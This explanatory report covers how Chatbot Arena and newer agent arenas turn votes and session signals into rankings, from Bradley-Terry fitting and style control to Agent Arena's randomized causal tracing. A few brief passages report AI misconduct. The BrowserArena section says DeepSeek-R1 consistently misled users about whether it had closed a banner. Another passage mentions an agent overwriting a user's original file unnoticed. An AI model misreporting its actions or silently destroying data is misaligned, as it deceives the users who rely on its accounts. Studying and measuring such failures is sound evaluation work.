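With 50 models there are 1,225 possible pairs, and spreading votes evenly over them would waste many on pairs whose result is already clear. In the week after the launch, Zheng and colleagues first chose pairs they expected to be close and then switched to choosing at random. The 2024 paper describes a more systematic rule, which favours the pair whose next vote should reduce uncertainty the most. The chance of showing pair *a* is proportional to

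√(σ<sub>a</sub>² / n<sub>a</sub>) − √(σ<sub>a</sub>² / (n<sub>a</sub> + 1))

where n<sub>a</sub> is the number of votes on the pair so far and σ<sub>a</sub>² measures how much those votes vary. If the votes on two pairs vary equally, a pair with 10 votes is more than 900 times as likely to come up as a pair with 1,000.

Chiang and colleagues tested the new rule for choosing pairs of models on simulated votes based on 213,576 real ones. Estimating the win rates of individual pairs to a set precision took 6,800 votes when pairs were chosen at random and 4,400 with the rule. But estimating the overall scores, which decide the ranking, took 17,200 votes with random choice and 16,400 with the rule, only about 5% fewer.

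The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, which would distort the scores if every vote counted equally. The calculation therefore divides each vote's weight by the chance that the site would show that pair, so a vote on a pair that comes up half as often counts twice as much. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, gives public models roughly equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments. The April 2026 version gave new and leading models as examples of those Arena might show more often. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it enters the ranking. Developers may also test several unreleased versions in private, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticizes and the section on gaming covers.

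### Filtering out suspicious votes

Anyone can vote, including people who type "hi" a hundred times and click at random. Chiang and colleagues designed a test that compares each visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs. Suppose 99 people have already judged a pair and 9 of them preferred the second model. A new vote for that model gets the value

p = (1 + 9) / (99 + 1) = 0.10

A small p means that few people voted this way before. A vote for the first model gets p = 1, which is no evidence of odd voting. The test adds up −2 log p over the visitor's votes and flags the visitor if the sum is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Ten votes with p = 0.10 give a sum of 46, against a threshold of about 35 at the stricter of the paper's two settings. The site checks at five random moments within the first hundred votes, so that cheaters can't time their behaviour around the test.

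To check the test, the team picked 25 visitors who had entered obviously meaningless input and 25 normal ones. At the stricter setting, the test flagged 14 people, 13 of them from the bad group. Chiang and colleagues report this as a true positive rate of about 90%, but that figure is the share of flagged visitors who were bad. The test caught only about half of the 25 bad visitors. Those it missed behaved strangely only some of the time, as a sensible cheat would.

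### From Elo to Bradley-Terry

Chatbot Arena began with the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. If model A has rating R<sub>A</sub> and model B has rating R<sub>B</sub>, the expected score of A is

E<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

After each battle, A's rating changes by the difference between the actual and the expected result:

new R<sub>A</sub> = R<sub>A</sub> + K × (S<sub>A</sub> − E<sub>A</sub>)

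S<sub>A</sub> is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. With K = 32, a model rated 1,000 that beats one rated 1,100 gains about 20 points, because it had only a 36% chance of winning. If it loses, it drops by about 12 points.

In Elo, a setting called K determines how far one result moves a rating, and rankings can depend on such settings (University of Michigan, 2025). A large K gives more weight to recent battles, which makes sense for a chess player who is improving, but a language model with fixed parameters doesn't improve. The same votes in a different order also give different Elo ratings. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that a score updated after every result can adapt to change but never settles on the true value.

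LMSYS first dealt with this by shuffling the votes 1,000 times and combining the results, which gave stable ratings but exaggerated the uncertainty. In December 2023 it switched to the Bradley-Terry model, as it explained in *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023). This model assumes that every system has one fixed strength, ξ, and that the chance of model *m* beating model *m′* is

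P(*m* beats *m′*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>ξ<sub>m′</sub> − ξ<sub>m</sub></sup>)

It has the same shape as the Elo formula. The difference is that a computer looks at all the votes at once and finds the strengths that make them most probable. Formally, it minimizes

Σ − [H log *p* + (1 − H) log(1 − *p*)]

over all battles, with the weights described above. H is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and *p* is the chance that the strengths gave it. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

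In the simplest case, two models are compared in 100 votes and the better one wins 64. The best-fitting difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 64/36, or 0.575. Multiplying by 400/ln 10, about 174, converts this to 100 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Conversely, a 100-point gap means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−100/400</sup>) = 64% for the stronger model.

| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher model |
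|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

In the December 2023 ranking, GPT-4-Turbo had 1217 points and Claude 2.1 had 1118, so GPT-4-Turbo's expected score against Claude 2.1 was about 64%. A tie counts as half a win, so this score could mean 50% wins, 28% ties and 22% losses.

The assumption that a model's strength is fixed led LMSYS to rate different versions of the same commercial model separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which seemed to support users' complaints that GPT-4 had become worse. But the site had retired the March version when the June one arrived, so it had never been compared with newer competitors. Weighting can't fill that gap, though it can correct for pairs that are rarely compared. The voters might also have changed. LMSYS put the March version back online, and it was still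 doing well after 1,000 new votes.

### What a score means

A Bradley-Terry score is relative. If Arena added 500 points to every model's score, the predictions would stay the same, because they depend only on the gaps between scores. A score of 1,200 doesn't mean a model gets any particular share of its answers right, and two terrible models could still be 100 points apart.

Scores from different dates are also hard to compare directly. Vicuna-13B ranked first in May 2023 with 1169 points, while the larger Vicuna-33B had 1093 that December. In May Vicuna's opponents were eight other open models, but by December they included GPT-4-Turbo, so the score was lower even though Vicuna hadn't become worse.

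The model also reduces each system's abilities to one number. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, then A should beat C 76% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly. This fails if C is good at exactly the things A is bad at. Chiang and colleagues know that the assumption isn't strictly true, so they calculate uncertainty with a method that still works when it is false. The resulting interval shows how precisely the votes determine the overall score, but results for an individual pair may still differ from the prediction.

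Each score has a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in, say, 95% of cases. More votes make it narrower. Arena has since November 2025 published two kinds of rank. The raw rank simply orders the scores. The rank spread runs from the best rank a model could have to the worst, given everyone's intervals. An invented example with three models:

| Model | Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
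|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1494–1506 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1492 | 1486–1498 | 2 | 1–2 |
| C | 1480 | 1475–1485 | 3 | 3 |

A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. No model's interval lies entirely above B's, so B might be first and is tied with A. The intervals of A and B both lie entirely above C's, so C can rank no higher than third.

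The 2024 paper used only each model's best possible rank, so A and B would both have been number one. This guards against ranking a model too low, but not against ranking it too high. It also explains why several companies could truthfully advertise first place in the same week.

The confidence intervals account only for random variation in which votes came in. They would be just as narrow if every voter liked long answers or if every voter were a programmer. Chiang and colleagues expected most of their voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models.

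### Do voters agree with careful judges?

The ranking is reliable only if the votes are, and the founders tested the votes in two studies. Zheng and colleagues (2023) mainly studied whether GPT-4 could replace human judges, but they also measured how often people agree with each other. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. In one example, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence begins with the letter A.

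Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. On the opening questions, two people who both picked a winner picked the same one 81% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time. With ties included, people agreed with each other 63% of the time and with GPT-4 66% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In a sample of 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with the public 87% of the time without ties and 64% with them.

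These averages include many easy cases, such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B. When two models were close, GPT-4's agreement with people fell to about 70%, and these close comparisons decide the top of a ranking.

Model judges also had faults. Zheng and colleagues showed them pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and Claude 24%. When the team padded 23 answers by repeating a list in other words, GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments, even though it could solve some of these problems itself. When it first worked out its own solution and used that as a reference, the failures fell to 3.

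The 2023 data were too limited to show whether model judges favour their own answers. According to a summary that Arena published in September 2026, model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. This is a fair argument for keeping human judges, even though they have other flaws.

In their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues examined the public's prompts and votes more directly. They used software to group the prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, from poetry to medical questions, the largest of which held only 1% of the prompts. This is good evidence that the votes don't come from one narrow kind of request, but the researchers acknowledge that the mix may not match what people ask in offices or hospitals.

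Some topics also separate models better than others. The team took 30 prompts from each of several clusters and had GPT-4-Turbo judge GPT-4 against Llama-2-70B. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on prompts about programming games in Python, but only 53.3% on prompts about film recommendations. Most models can recommend a film, so votes on such prompts are weak evidence of which model is stronger.

To check the votes, graduate students at Berkeley rejudged a sample of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and a sample of battles between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up facts online.

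| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Public agrees with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Public agrees with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The experts agree with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate with the public | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate with the experts | 89.4% and 86.9% | 82.5% and 89.4% |

The public ranked the models in the right order, but in all four comparisons the experts favoured the stronger model more often. Chiang and colleagues attribute this mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. On the rating scale, the public's win rate of 81.2% corresponds to a gap of about 254 points, while the experts' figures correspond to roughly 330 and 370. Careless votes therefore make the gap between models look smaller than it is. Enough votes will still reveal the right order if the mistakes are random, but more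 votes won't help if voters all err in the same direction, for instance by trusting whatever sounds confident. Arena has since added a ranking that adjusts for factual accuracy, which a later section examines.

GPT-4-Turbo was also the clear favourite in both pairings. The study supports the claim that the public can tell a strong model from a weak one, but it didn't test two leading models ten points apart.

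### Style control

By the summer of 2024, some rankings looked odd. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, shared a rank with the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) examined whether voters were rewarding long answers with many headings and bold type.

The method adds style to the Bradley-Terry calculation as if it were another competitor. For each battle,

P(left model wins) = sigmoid(ξ<sub>left</sub> − ξ<sub>right</sub> + γ · Z)

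The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Z lists the differences in style between the two answers, and γ measures how much each difference affects votes. The regression estimates γ together with the models' strengths, ξ, so that wins a model's formatting can explain no longer raise its strength.

LMSYS measured four features of each answer: its length and the number of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. LMSYS then normalized the results to make the four effects comparable.

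Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If two models are equally strong, one extra unit of length on the normalized scale raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, equivalent to about 43 rating points.

| Model | Overall rank before | Adjusted for length only | Adjusted for formatting only | Adjusted for both |
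|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, the largest drop in the table, but the top of the ranking hardly changed. In a separate ranking based on hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first.

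The adjusted ranking may also be wrong because, as LMSYS acknowledges, it only observed which answers won and didn't experiment with their length. A model that works through a mathematics problem step by step writes a longer answer and is more likely to be right, so style control may subtract some of the credit it earned by being right. To separate the effects of length and correctness, someone would have to show voters long and short versions of the same answer at random. LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials. Arena acknowledges that a later adjustment for sentiment has the same weakness.

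The same technique works for biases unrelated to style. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the calculation and began counting these votes in May.

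### Expert prompts and open code

As models improve, more prompts become like the film recommendations, where the answers are about equally good. Arena publishes separate rankings for different kinds of request, and in December 2025 it introduced Arena Expert, which ranks models on expert-level prompts. An accompanying analysis compared models that reason at length before answering with models that don't, on both expert and general prompts. Harder prompts should separate strong models better, but their answers are also harder for voters to judge. Voters may have to assess an answer on protein folding, for example, and the founders' study of expert agreement didn't include this case.

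Li, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks*, turned public prompts into a fixed test. Their software uses language models to pick good open-ended prompts from large collections, so the test is cheap to replace when it becomes too easy. The questions come from real people, as in the arena, but every model answers the same ones.

In December 2025, LMArena also released Arena-Rank, the program that calculates its rankings, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Nobody had maintained the older public code since the project became a company. Arena-Rank includes the weighting for uneven sampling and the style adjustment, and calculates confidence intervals with a formula instead of thousands of repeated samples. It runs more than 30 times as fast as the old version.

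Outsiders can now download a public set of about 140,000 votes, run the ranking program, change an assumption and see which models move up or down. Because Arena publishes only some of its votes, however, they can check the method thoroughly but today's ranking only in part. In April 2026, Arena released the full history of its published rankings, which helps researchers study how scores changed but doesn't include the unpublished votes. For a fixed benchmark with public tasks, outsiders can check both the method and the ranking.

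### AutoEval: votes without voters

Collecting enough votes to rank a new model can take days. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a provisional score in under an hour. It uses a reward model, a program trained on millions of past votes to predict which answer people will prefer.

AutoEval takes real prompts from recent battles, along with the answers that one of the models gave. It then has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model gives each answer a number, *r*, and the difference between the two numbers becomes a fractional vote:

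P(new answer wins) = e<sup>r<sub>new</sub></sup> / (e<sup>r<sub>new</sub></sup> + e<sup>r<sub>old</sub></sup>)

If the new answer's number is 0.58 higher, that answer receives 64% of a vote, which corresponds to the 100-point gap above. The usual calculation then combines these artificial votes with the human votes for other models. The score carries an "AutoEval" label until enough people have voted.

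Arena tested AutoEval with a reward model trained on votes up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to all models released later. The automatic and human rankings had a correlation above 0.98. Among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two over 90% of the time when their true scores were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 apart. Human votes don't distinguish models within 5 points of each other either.

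These results are impressive, and the test was fair because the models were new to the program. But AutoEval predicts what voters will like, so it favors long or confident answers if voters do. It also loses part of the original argument for public voting, since users no longer judge the answers to their own questions. Arena lists changing tastes as a difficulty, so the reward model needs new human votes to stay accurate.

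### What a vote leaves out when the model acts

The first ranking used 4,700 votes on nine models. Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explicado* (2026) reports that the text ranking had 5,781,909 votes on 339 models on 11 April 2026. It also cites Arena's figures of more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and about 60 million conversations a month. All the text votes ever cast therefore amount to less than a tenth of one month's conversations. Many of those conversations don't offer a vote, but the ranking still reflects only the small part of the site's use in which people compared two answers and voted.

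At this scale, chance is no longer the main worry. A vote is also reasonable evidence about a reply such as the email to the landlord, since the voter can see everything the model did. But much of an agent's work is hidden from the voter, who may pick the sales chart with clearer labels without noticing a missing month. The vote also doesn't record that the agent overwrote the original file.

Later arenas try to collect more than votes. *DSArena* (2026) compares agents that carry out a whole data analysis, from cleaning the data to writing a report. It asks voters for their reasons and records objective features of each agent's run and report. Even so, a single vote covers a long chain of decisions. Arena describes the same difficulty in multi-turn conversations, where the last vote may reflect something much earlier and it is hard to tell which behaviour the voter liked.

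Side-by-side comparison is also harder when models take actions that have effects. Two chatbots can each draft an email for a voter to compare, but if two agents each send one, the recipient gets both. A tester who wants a blind vote on agents usually has to give each one its own copy of the files or the website, which means building something close to a controlled environment again.

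## The case for scoring agents during real work

In some of the heaviest sessions on Arena's website in mid-2026, people had agents build a live schedule of televised sport, an autopilot for an underwater vehicle and a system for financial research, all jobs for which nobody had written a test.

When Arena (2026) launched its Agent Arena ranking that June, it argued that test writers can't keep up. As agents improve, people give them more kinds of work and more complicated jobs, so a fixed test needs more varied and harder tasks. METR's experience shows that even fifty long tasks can take many expert hours. Live sessions need no test writers, because users bring harder work as soon as they think an agent can do it.

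A work session also contains much more evidence than a vote does. The user corrects the agent, thanks it, complains, downloads the finished file or gives up halfway. The computer returns a result or an error message for every command.

Several research teams first tried to keep the vote and give the models something to act on.

### Two agents on two identical computers

Computer Agent Arena, the site built by Wang and colleagues, gives each agent its own computer. A visitor picks Windows or Ubuntu and sets up the desktop, either by choosing one of more than 600 prepared starting points or by uploading files, opening websites or copying in a code project. The visitor then types a task. In the paper's example, the agent has to send a CV from the desktop to a channel called "Jobs" on the messaging service Slack.

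Two anonymous agents start on cloud computers with the same software, files and settings. They work at the same time so that websites are less likely to change between attempts. At each step, an agent receives a screenshot and replies with an action, such as clicking or typing. It can also declare the task finished or impossible, or ask the user a question.

The visitor watches both recordings side by side and votes for A, B or a tie. The visitor also answers separate questions about whether each agent got the task right and whether it worked safely and efficiently, and can mark individual steps as good or bad. The site reveals the agents' names afterwards and turns the votes into Bradley-Terry scores, as Chatbot Arena does.

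Wang and colleagues collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201, after removing duplicates, small talk, tasks that don't suit a desktop, and agents that almost always failed. Of the 12 agents left, Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 1,167 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro last with 829. Users judged the work of the top two correct only 52% of the time.

The users were less like everyday users than the design suggests. Of the 1,058 participants, 821 came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid research. Everyone had to bring a real computer task, but a person paid to think of one probably cares less about the result than someone with a job application due that evening.

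The labels look fairly reliable. Three people independently relabelled 100 sampled recordings. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's α, was 0.78 for correctness, 0.72 for preference, 0.70 for efficiency and 0.68 for safety, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Because users judged correctness as well as voting, the team could study which qualities won votes. Reassuringly, agents that got more tasks right won more often. When both agents were right, users showed no consistent preference for the one that was faster or took fewer steps. This seems to contradict the OpenAgents team's finding that slow agents made a bad product. Perhaps these users minded waiting less because they were paid.

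Correctness didn't fully explain which agents users preferred. In 100 cases examined more closely, users sometimes preferred an agent that had failed if it had understood the request, made some progress or tried to repair its mistakes. Agents that asked one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or kept asking. This is only a correlation, and agents may ask more questions on some kinds of task than on others. But the pattern makes sense here, because the users' requests averaged about 17 words and often left out details such as where a file was.

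The finer feedback also exposed faults that a vote alone would hide. Agents lost track of information in long jobs, such as converting many files, and added text where they should have replaced it. But users could judge only what appeared on the screen. CoAct-1, an agent that both clicks and writes code, often chose the wrong tool for general tasks, and the resulting errors didn't show in the recordings. Its ranking was low compared with its benchmark score, a gap covered in the next section.

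### Votes inside the editor and on the open web

Copilot Arena is a code-editor plug-in that offers programmers two suggestions from different models as they work and records which one they pick. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 11,000 of these choices across 10 models. The resulting ranking differed from those of existing tests, and preferences varied more with the kind of task than with the programming language.

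Voting in Copilot Arena takes programmers almost no extra effort, because choosing a suggestion is already part of their work. But the models only suggest code. They don't run it, read the error and try again, so Copilot Arena tests a component of a language agent more than the agent itself.

*BrowserArena* (2025) runs two agents on live websites with tasks from users, who compare the results and comment on individual steps. The researchers used those comments to identify three recurring problems: CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners and going directly to a web address. They then built small, fixed tests targeting each problem and found, for instance, that DeepSeek-R1 consistently misled users about whether it had closed a banner.

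Every head-to-head test of agents doubles the work. Computer Agent Arena needs two computers and a patient observer for each vote, which helps explain why it has thousands of votes while Chatbot Arena has millions. People doing real work also have little reason to watch a second agent repeat a task the first has finished, such as sending a CV.

### One session in Agent Arena

In Agent Arena, people work with one agent rather than two. They do this in the site's Agent Mode, which opened on 4 June 2026, for as long as they like. The site chooses the main model at random at the start of each session and, according to its help page (Arena, 2026), doesn't reveal it even afterwards.

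Suppose a user uploads the sales table from the first section and asks for a chart of monthly totals. The agent writes a short program and runs it through Bash, but the program fails because the agent misread the date column. The agent's second command also fails, but its third works. The user sees the chart and writes, "No, leave out the refunds." The agent removes them, and the user writes "perfect" and clicks the approval button.

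Arena extracts signals from the trace of such a session, which are separate measures of how the work went. A session can contain several tasks, and Arena scores most signals separately for each task. It began with five signals and now uses four, two of which it has redefined.

| Signal in June 2026 | Definition in June | Since 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | the user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task | the same measure under the name Task Completion |
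| Praise vs. complaint | success if explicit praise outnumbers explicit complaints | unchanged |
| Steerability | after a correction, whether the user accepts the agent's fix | covers every reply that can be judged, and repeated corrections count more heavily |
| Bash recovery | after a failed command, how many more the agent needs until one works, with a penalty for giving up | Bash Reliability: failures caused by the agent, per command |
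| Tool hallucination | failure if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | retired |

Under the June definitions, the session above counts as a success on the approval click, the praise and the correction. It loses some credit on Bash recovery because the agent needed two more commands after the first error. Under the current definition, two of the agent's three commands failed. The correction now counts against the agent too, because a perfect agent might have asked about refunds first.

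The help page defines Bash Reliability in two ways. One definition counts a command as a failure if the agent caused the error, and the other counts retries after a failure. The second is out of date because Arena replaced it on 12 October with failures per command, which the November update did not change. The page's description of Steerability, which covers only the reply after a correction, is also out of date because the rule changed on 30 September.

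Both changes fixed scores that had ignored error-free work. The old Steerability score counted only how an agent did after a user corrected it, so an agent that made many mistakes had many chances to succeed and one that was right the first time got no credit. The old Bash score ignored sessions in which every command worked.

According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which copies the company's announcements, Arena dropped the tool hallucination signal because the leading models now rarely call tools that don't exist. Live signals can therefore become too easy, just as benchmark tasks do. The help page says all signals have equal weight, so removing this one raised the share of the three that depend on users' reactions from 60% of the score to 75%, and left Bash Reliability as the only signal that comes from the computer.

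### How the score isolates the model

If users chose their own models, the comparison would be unfair because people with the hardest problems might pick the strongest model, which would then collect the most complaints. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), a proposal for recording what coding agents do, points out that companies studying their own agents face this difficulty, since they can't otherwise separate a real effect from a favourable change in workload.

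Choosing the model at random removes this problem because each model gets, on average, the same mix of easy and hard jobs and of patient and angry users. Any difference in results too large to be due to chance must then come from the choice of model. Arena calls this method causal tracing. It works like a medical trial in which each session is a patient and each model is a treatment.

For one signal, let *Y* be the outcome of a session, such as 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. The treatment effect of model *m* is

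Effect(*m*) = E[*Y* if the model is *m*] − E[*Y* if the model comes from the baseline]

E is the average over all possible sessions. The baseline is a fixed mixture of models, usually in equal shares, so the effect measures how much better *m* does than an average model.

The site may give some models more sessions than others, and the calculation has to undo this. In plain notation, the estimate is

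Estimated effect(*m*) = [Σ<sub>sessions with *m*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>Y<sub>i</sub>* ÷ Σ<sub>sessions with *m*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>*] − [Σ<sub>all sessions</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>Y<sub>i</sub>* ÷ Σ<sub>all sessions</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>*]

The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is the model's share in the baseline divided by the chance that the site would choose it. Statisticians call this estimator self-normalized because it divides by the sum of the weights. Arena also gives recent sessions extra weight so the ranking reflects how agents perform now.

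An invented example with 1,000 sessions and three models shows what the weights do:

| Model | Sessions | Approved | Approval rate | Weight per session | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 300 | 60% | 2/3 | +10 points |
| B | 250 | 125 | 50% | 4/3 | 0 |
| C | 250 | 100 | 40% | 4/3 | −10 points |

Users approved 525 of the 1,000 sessions, so without weights the average would be 52.5%, and B would look worse than average only because the site showed the strong model A more often. With weights, each model counts as 333⅓ sessions and the average is 50%.

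Arena repeats the calculation for each signal and averages the results to get a headline score, which it called "net improvement". If A's effects on the five June signals were +10, +5, +3, +2 and 0 percentage points, its net improvement would be +4%.

The same method could measure other parts of an agent. So far, Agent Arena ranks only the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call, and only within Arena's own harness. If the site also chose the harness or the set of tools at random, it could estimate the effect of each one separately. In a study of 21 combinations of models and harnesses for coding, Arena (2026) found that the choice of harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar.

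### What people asked the agents to do

For one week in 2026, Arena published statistics on 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions.

| Kind of task | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 17.5% |
| Research and looking things up | 10.8% |
| Planning and brainstorming | 10.6% |
| Images and video | 10.2% |
| Creating documents | 9.1% |
| Debugging code | 8.9% |
| Everything else | 32.9% |

These figures are the best support for the argument about range. A benchmark built from bug reports, however good, would represent about 9% of this work, and all coding and debugging together make up only about a quarter.

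Agents made about 2 million tool calls during the week, including 936,000 Bash commands, 550,000 file writes and 275,000 web searches. The average session had about 16.5 calls. Agents wrote 40.3 million lines of code, and users downloaded files more than 50,000 times. The model's input in the final turn was at least 128,000 tokens in 32% of sessions and at least a million in 8%.

About 24% of sessions were not agentic because the model used no tools, and 59% included no Bash commands. Sessions without Bash commands provide no evidence of how reliable a model is on the command line, but they can still count towards the signals based on users.

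People also changed their behaviour during a session. Most began by handing the agent a whole job. After seeing its first reply, they took back control far more often than they gave it more freedom. Tests that use prewritten instructions or MINT's simulated user would not capture this change.

The site's features also shape what people ask for. The help page lists text files, web pages, images, PDFs and CSV tables as permitted uploads, but not Word or Excel files, so an accountant with a complicated Excel workbook is less likely to appear in the data than a programmer with a folder of code.

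Agent Mode has since moved closer to everyday work. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records that users could connect their GitHub code projects from August, and Gmail, Google Drive and other services from late October. An agent can now act in a user's real accounts, where a head-to-head vote would be impractical.

### From percentages to points

On 13 August 2026, the ranking by Arena (2026) covered 49 models and drew on 1,793,983 sessions. Among the models with a listed cost, Claude Opus 5 at its "High" setting ranked first, with a net improvement of 12.19% and a median cost of $1.78 per task. The "Max" setting, which lets the model do more work before it answers, scored slightly lower, at 11.95%, and cost $3.31.

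Arena's autumn chart, *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, shows Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) with a net improvement of 20.35% at $6.17 per task and GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) with 13.72% at $0.75.

The 8-point difference between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 does not measure how much the model improved, because the average they were compared with had changed. In the invented example, suppose a new model D joins with an approval rate of 70%. The average rises from 50% to 55%, and A's effect falls from +10 to +5 even though A performs exactly as before. Steady progress across the field would therefore make every old model appear to get worse.

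On 18 November, Arena therefore tied its scores to a set of established models, according to Releasebot. If models A, B and C were that set, A would keep its score when model D was added. The rankings now use scores such as 1,487 instead of percentages, and users can still switch to the raw results for each signal. The help page still includes a warning that a strong new model lowers the scores of all the others, which was true of the old scale.

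The new scores look like Chatbot Arena's, but they come from causal tracing rather than votes between two models, so a 100-point lead shouldn't be read as a 64% chance of winning.

By November the ranking covered 10.9 million sessions, and that month's update also split it into an overall index and six narrower ones. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, based on 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models, began as follows. Costs and times are medians per task.

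| Model and setting | Index | Task Completion score | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 | 26.4 min |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 | not available |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh), preliminary | 1,327 | 1,303 | $4.55 | 13.2 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,315 | 1,276 | $4.71 | 9.1 min |
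| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 1,313 | 1,277 | $5.53 | 19.1 min |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | 1,293 | $2.17 | 17.1 min |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points, but users confirmed its tasks as done about as often as those of its closest rivals. On Task Completion it is 8 points behind Sonnet 5.5 and only 4 ahead of Opus 5.5. Its lead must come from praise, steering and the command line. If the index is a plain average of the four signals, Fable 5.2 averages about 1,537 on those three and Opus 5.5 (Max) about 1,395. Someone who cares only about whether the task gets done might reasonably choose a cheaper model.

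The score does not account for cost or time. Moving Opus 5.5 from "High" to "Max" adds 65 points, but the median task costs nearly twice as much and takes almost three times as long. GPT-6.1 Terra at its "Medium" setting scores 1,190 for $0.22 a task, about 1/150 of the cost of Fable 5.2.

Measuring costs in real sessions is useful because list prices can be misleading. Arena found that some models with lower list prices cost more in practice, because they took more steps or because users needed more turns to get what they wanted. A fixed benchmark can measure the extra steps, but it can't easily measure the extra turns without a convincing simulated user.

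### Silent users and rescued sessions

Choosing the model at random makes the models' sessions comparable at the start, but the sessions with feedback may not be comparable, because the model can influence which users give it.

Many people probably take their file and leave without clicking anything. Suppose model A completes 800 of 1,000 tasks and model B completes 600. With both models, 5% of satisfied users click "approve", which gives A 40 approvals and B 30. Of A's 200 dissatisfied users, 20% click "disapprove", which gives A 40 disapprovals. But B apologizes so well that only 5% of its 400 dissatisfied users click "disapprove", which gives it 20. If the approval rate counts only tasks with a click, it is 50% for A and 60% for B. B scores higher even though it completes fewer tasks, and collecting more sessions wouldn't correct the result.

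Some users swear at an agent over a small error, and others stay polite even after it loses their work. Because both kinds are spread evenly across the models, these differences only add noise, which a large sample reduces. Bias arises when the model itself changes how users react, for example when its friendly tone keeps them from complaining.

The order of tasks can cause a similar bias. The site chooses a model once per session, so the first tasks are comparable. But a user who is pleased with the first result may give the same agent something harder, and good models would then face harder later tasks than bad ones. In the published week, sessions averaged only about 1.25 tasks, so the effect on the ranking is probably small. It could grow as people trust agents with longer projects.

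The site also sometimes changes the model partway through a session, which complicates scoring. Arena explains that when a reply is likely to fail and break the session, the system may switch to a different model so that the user can carry on. If the session still counts for the original model, that model gets credit for its replacement's work, but if the session is left out, the original model's record omits its worst failures.

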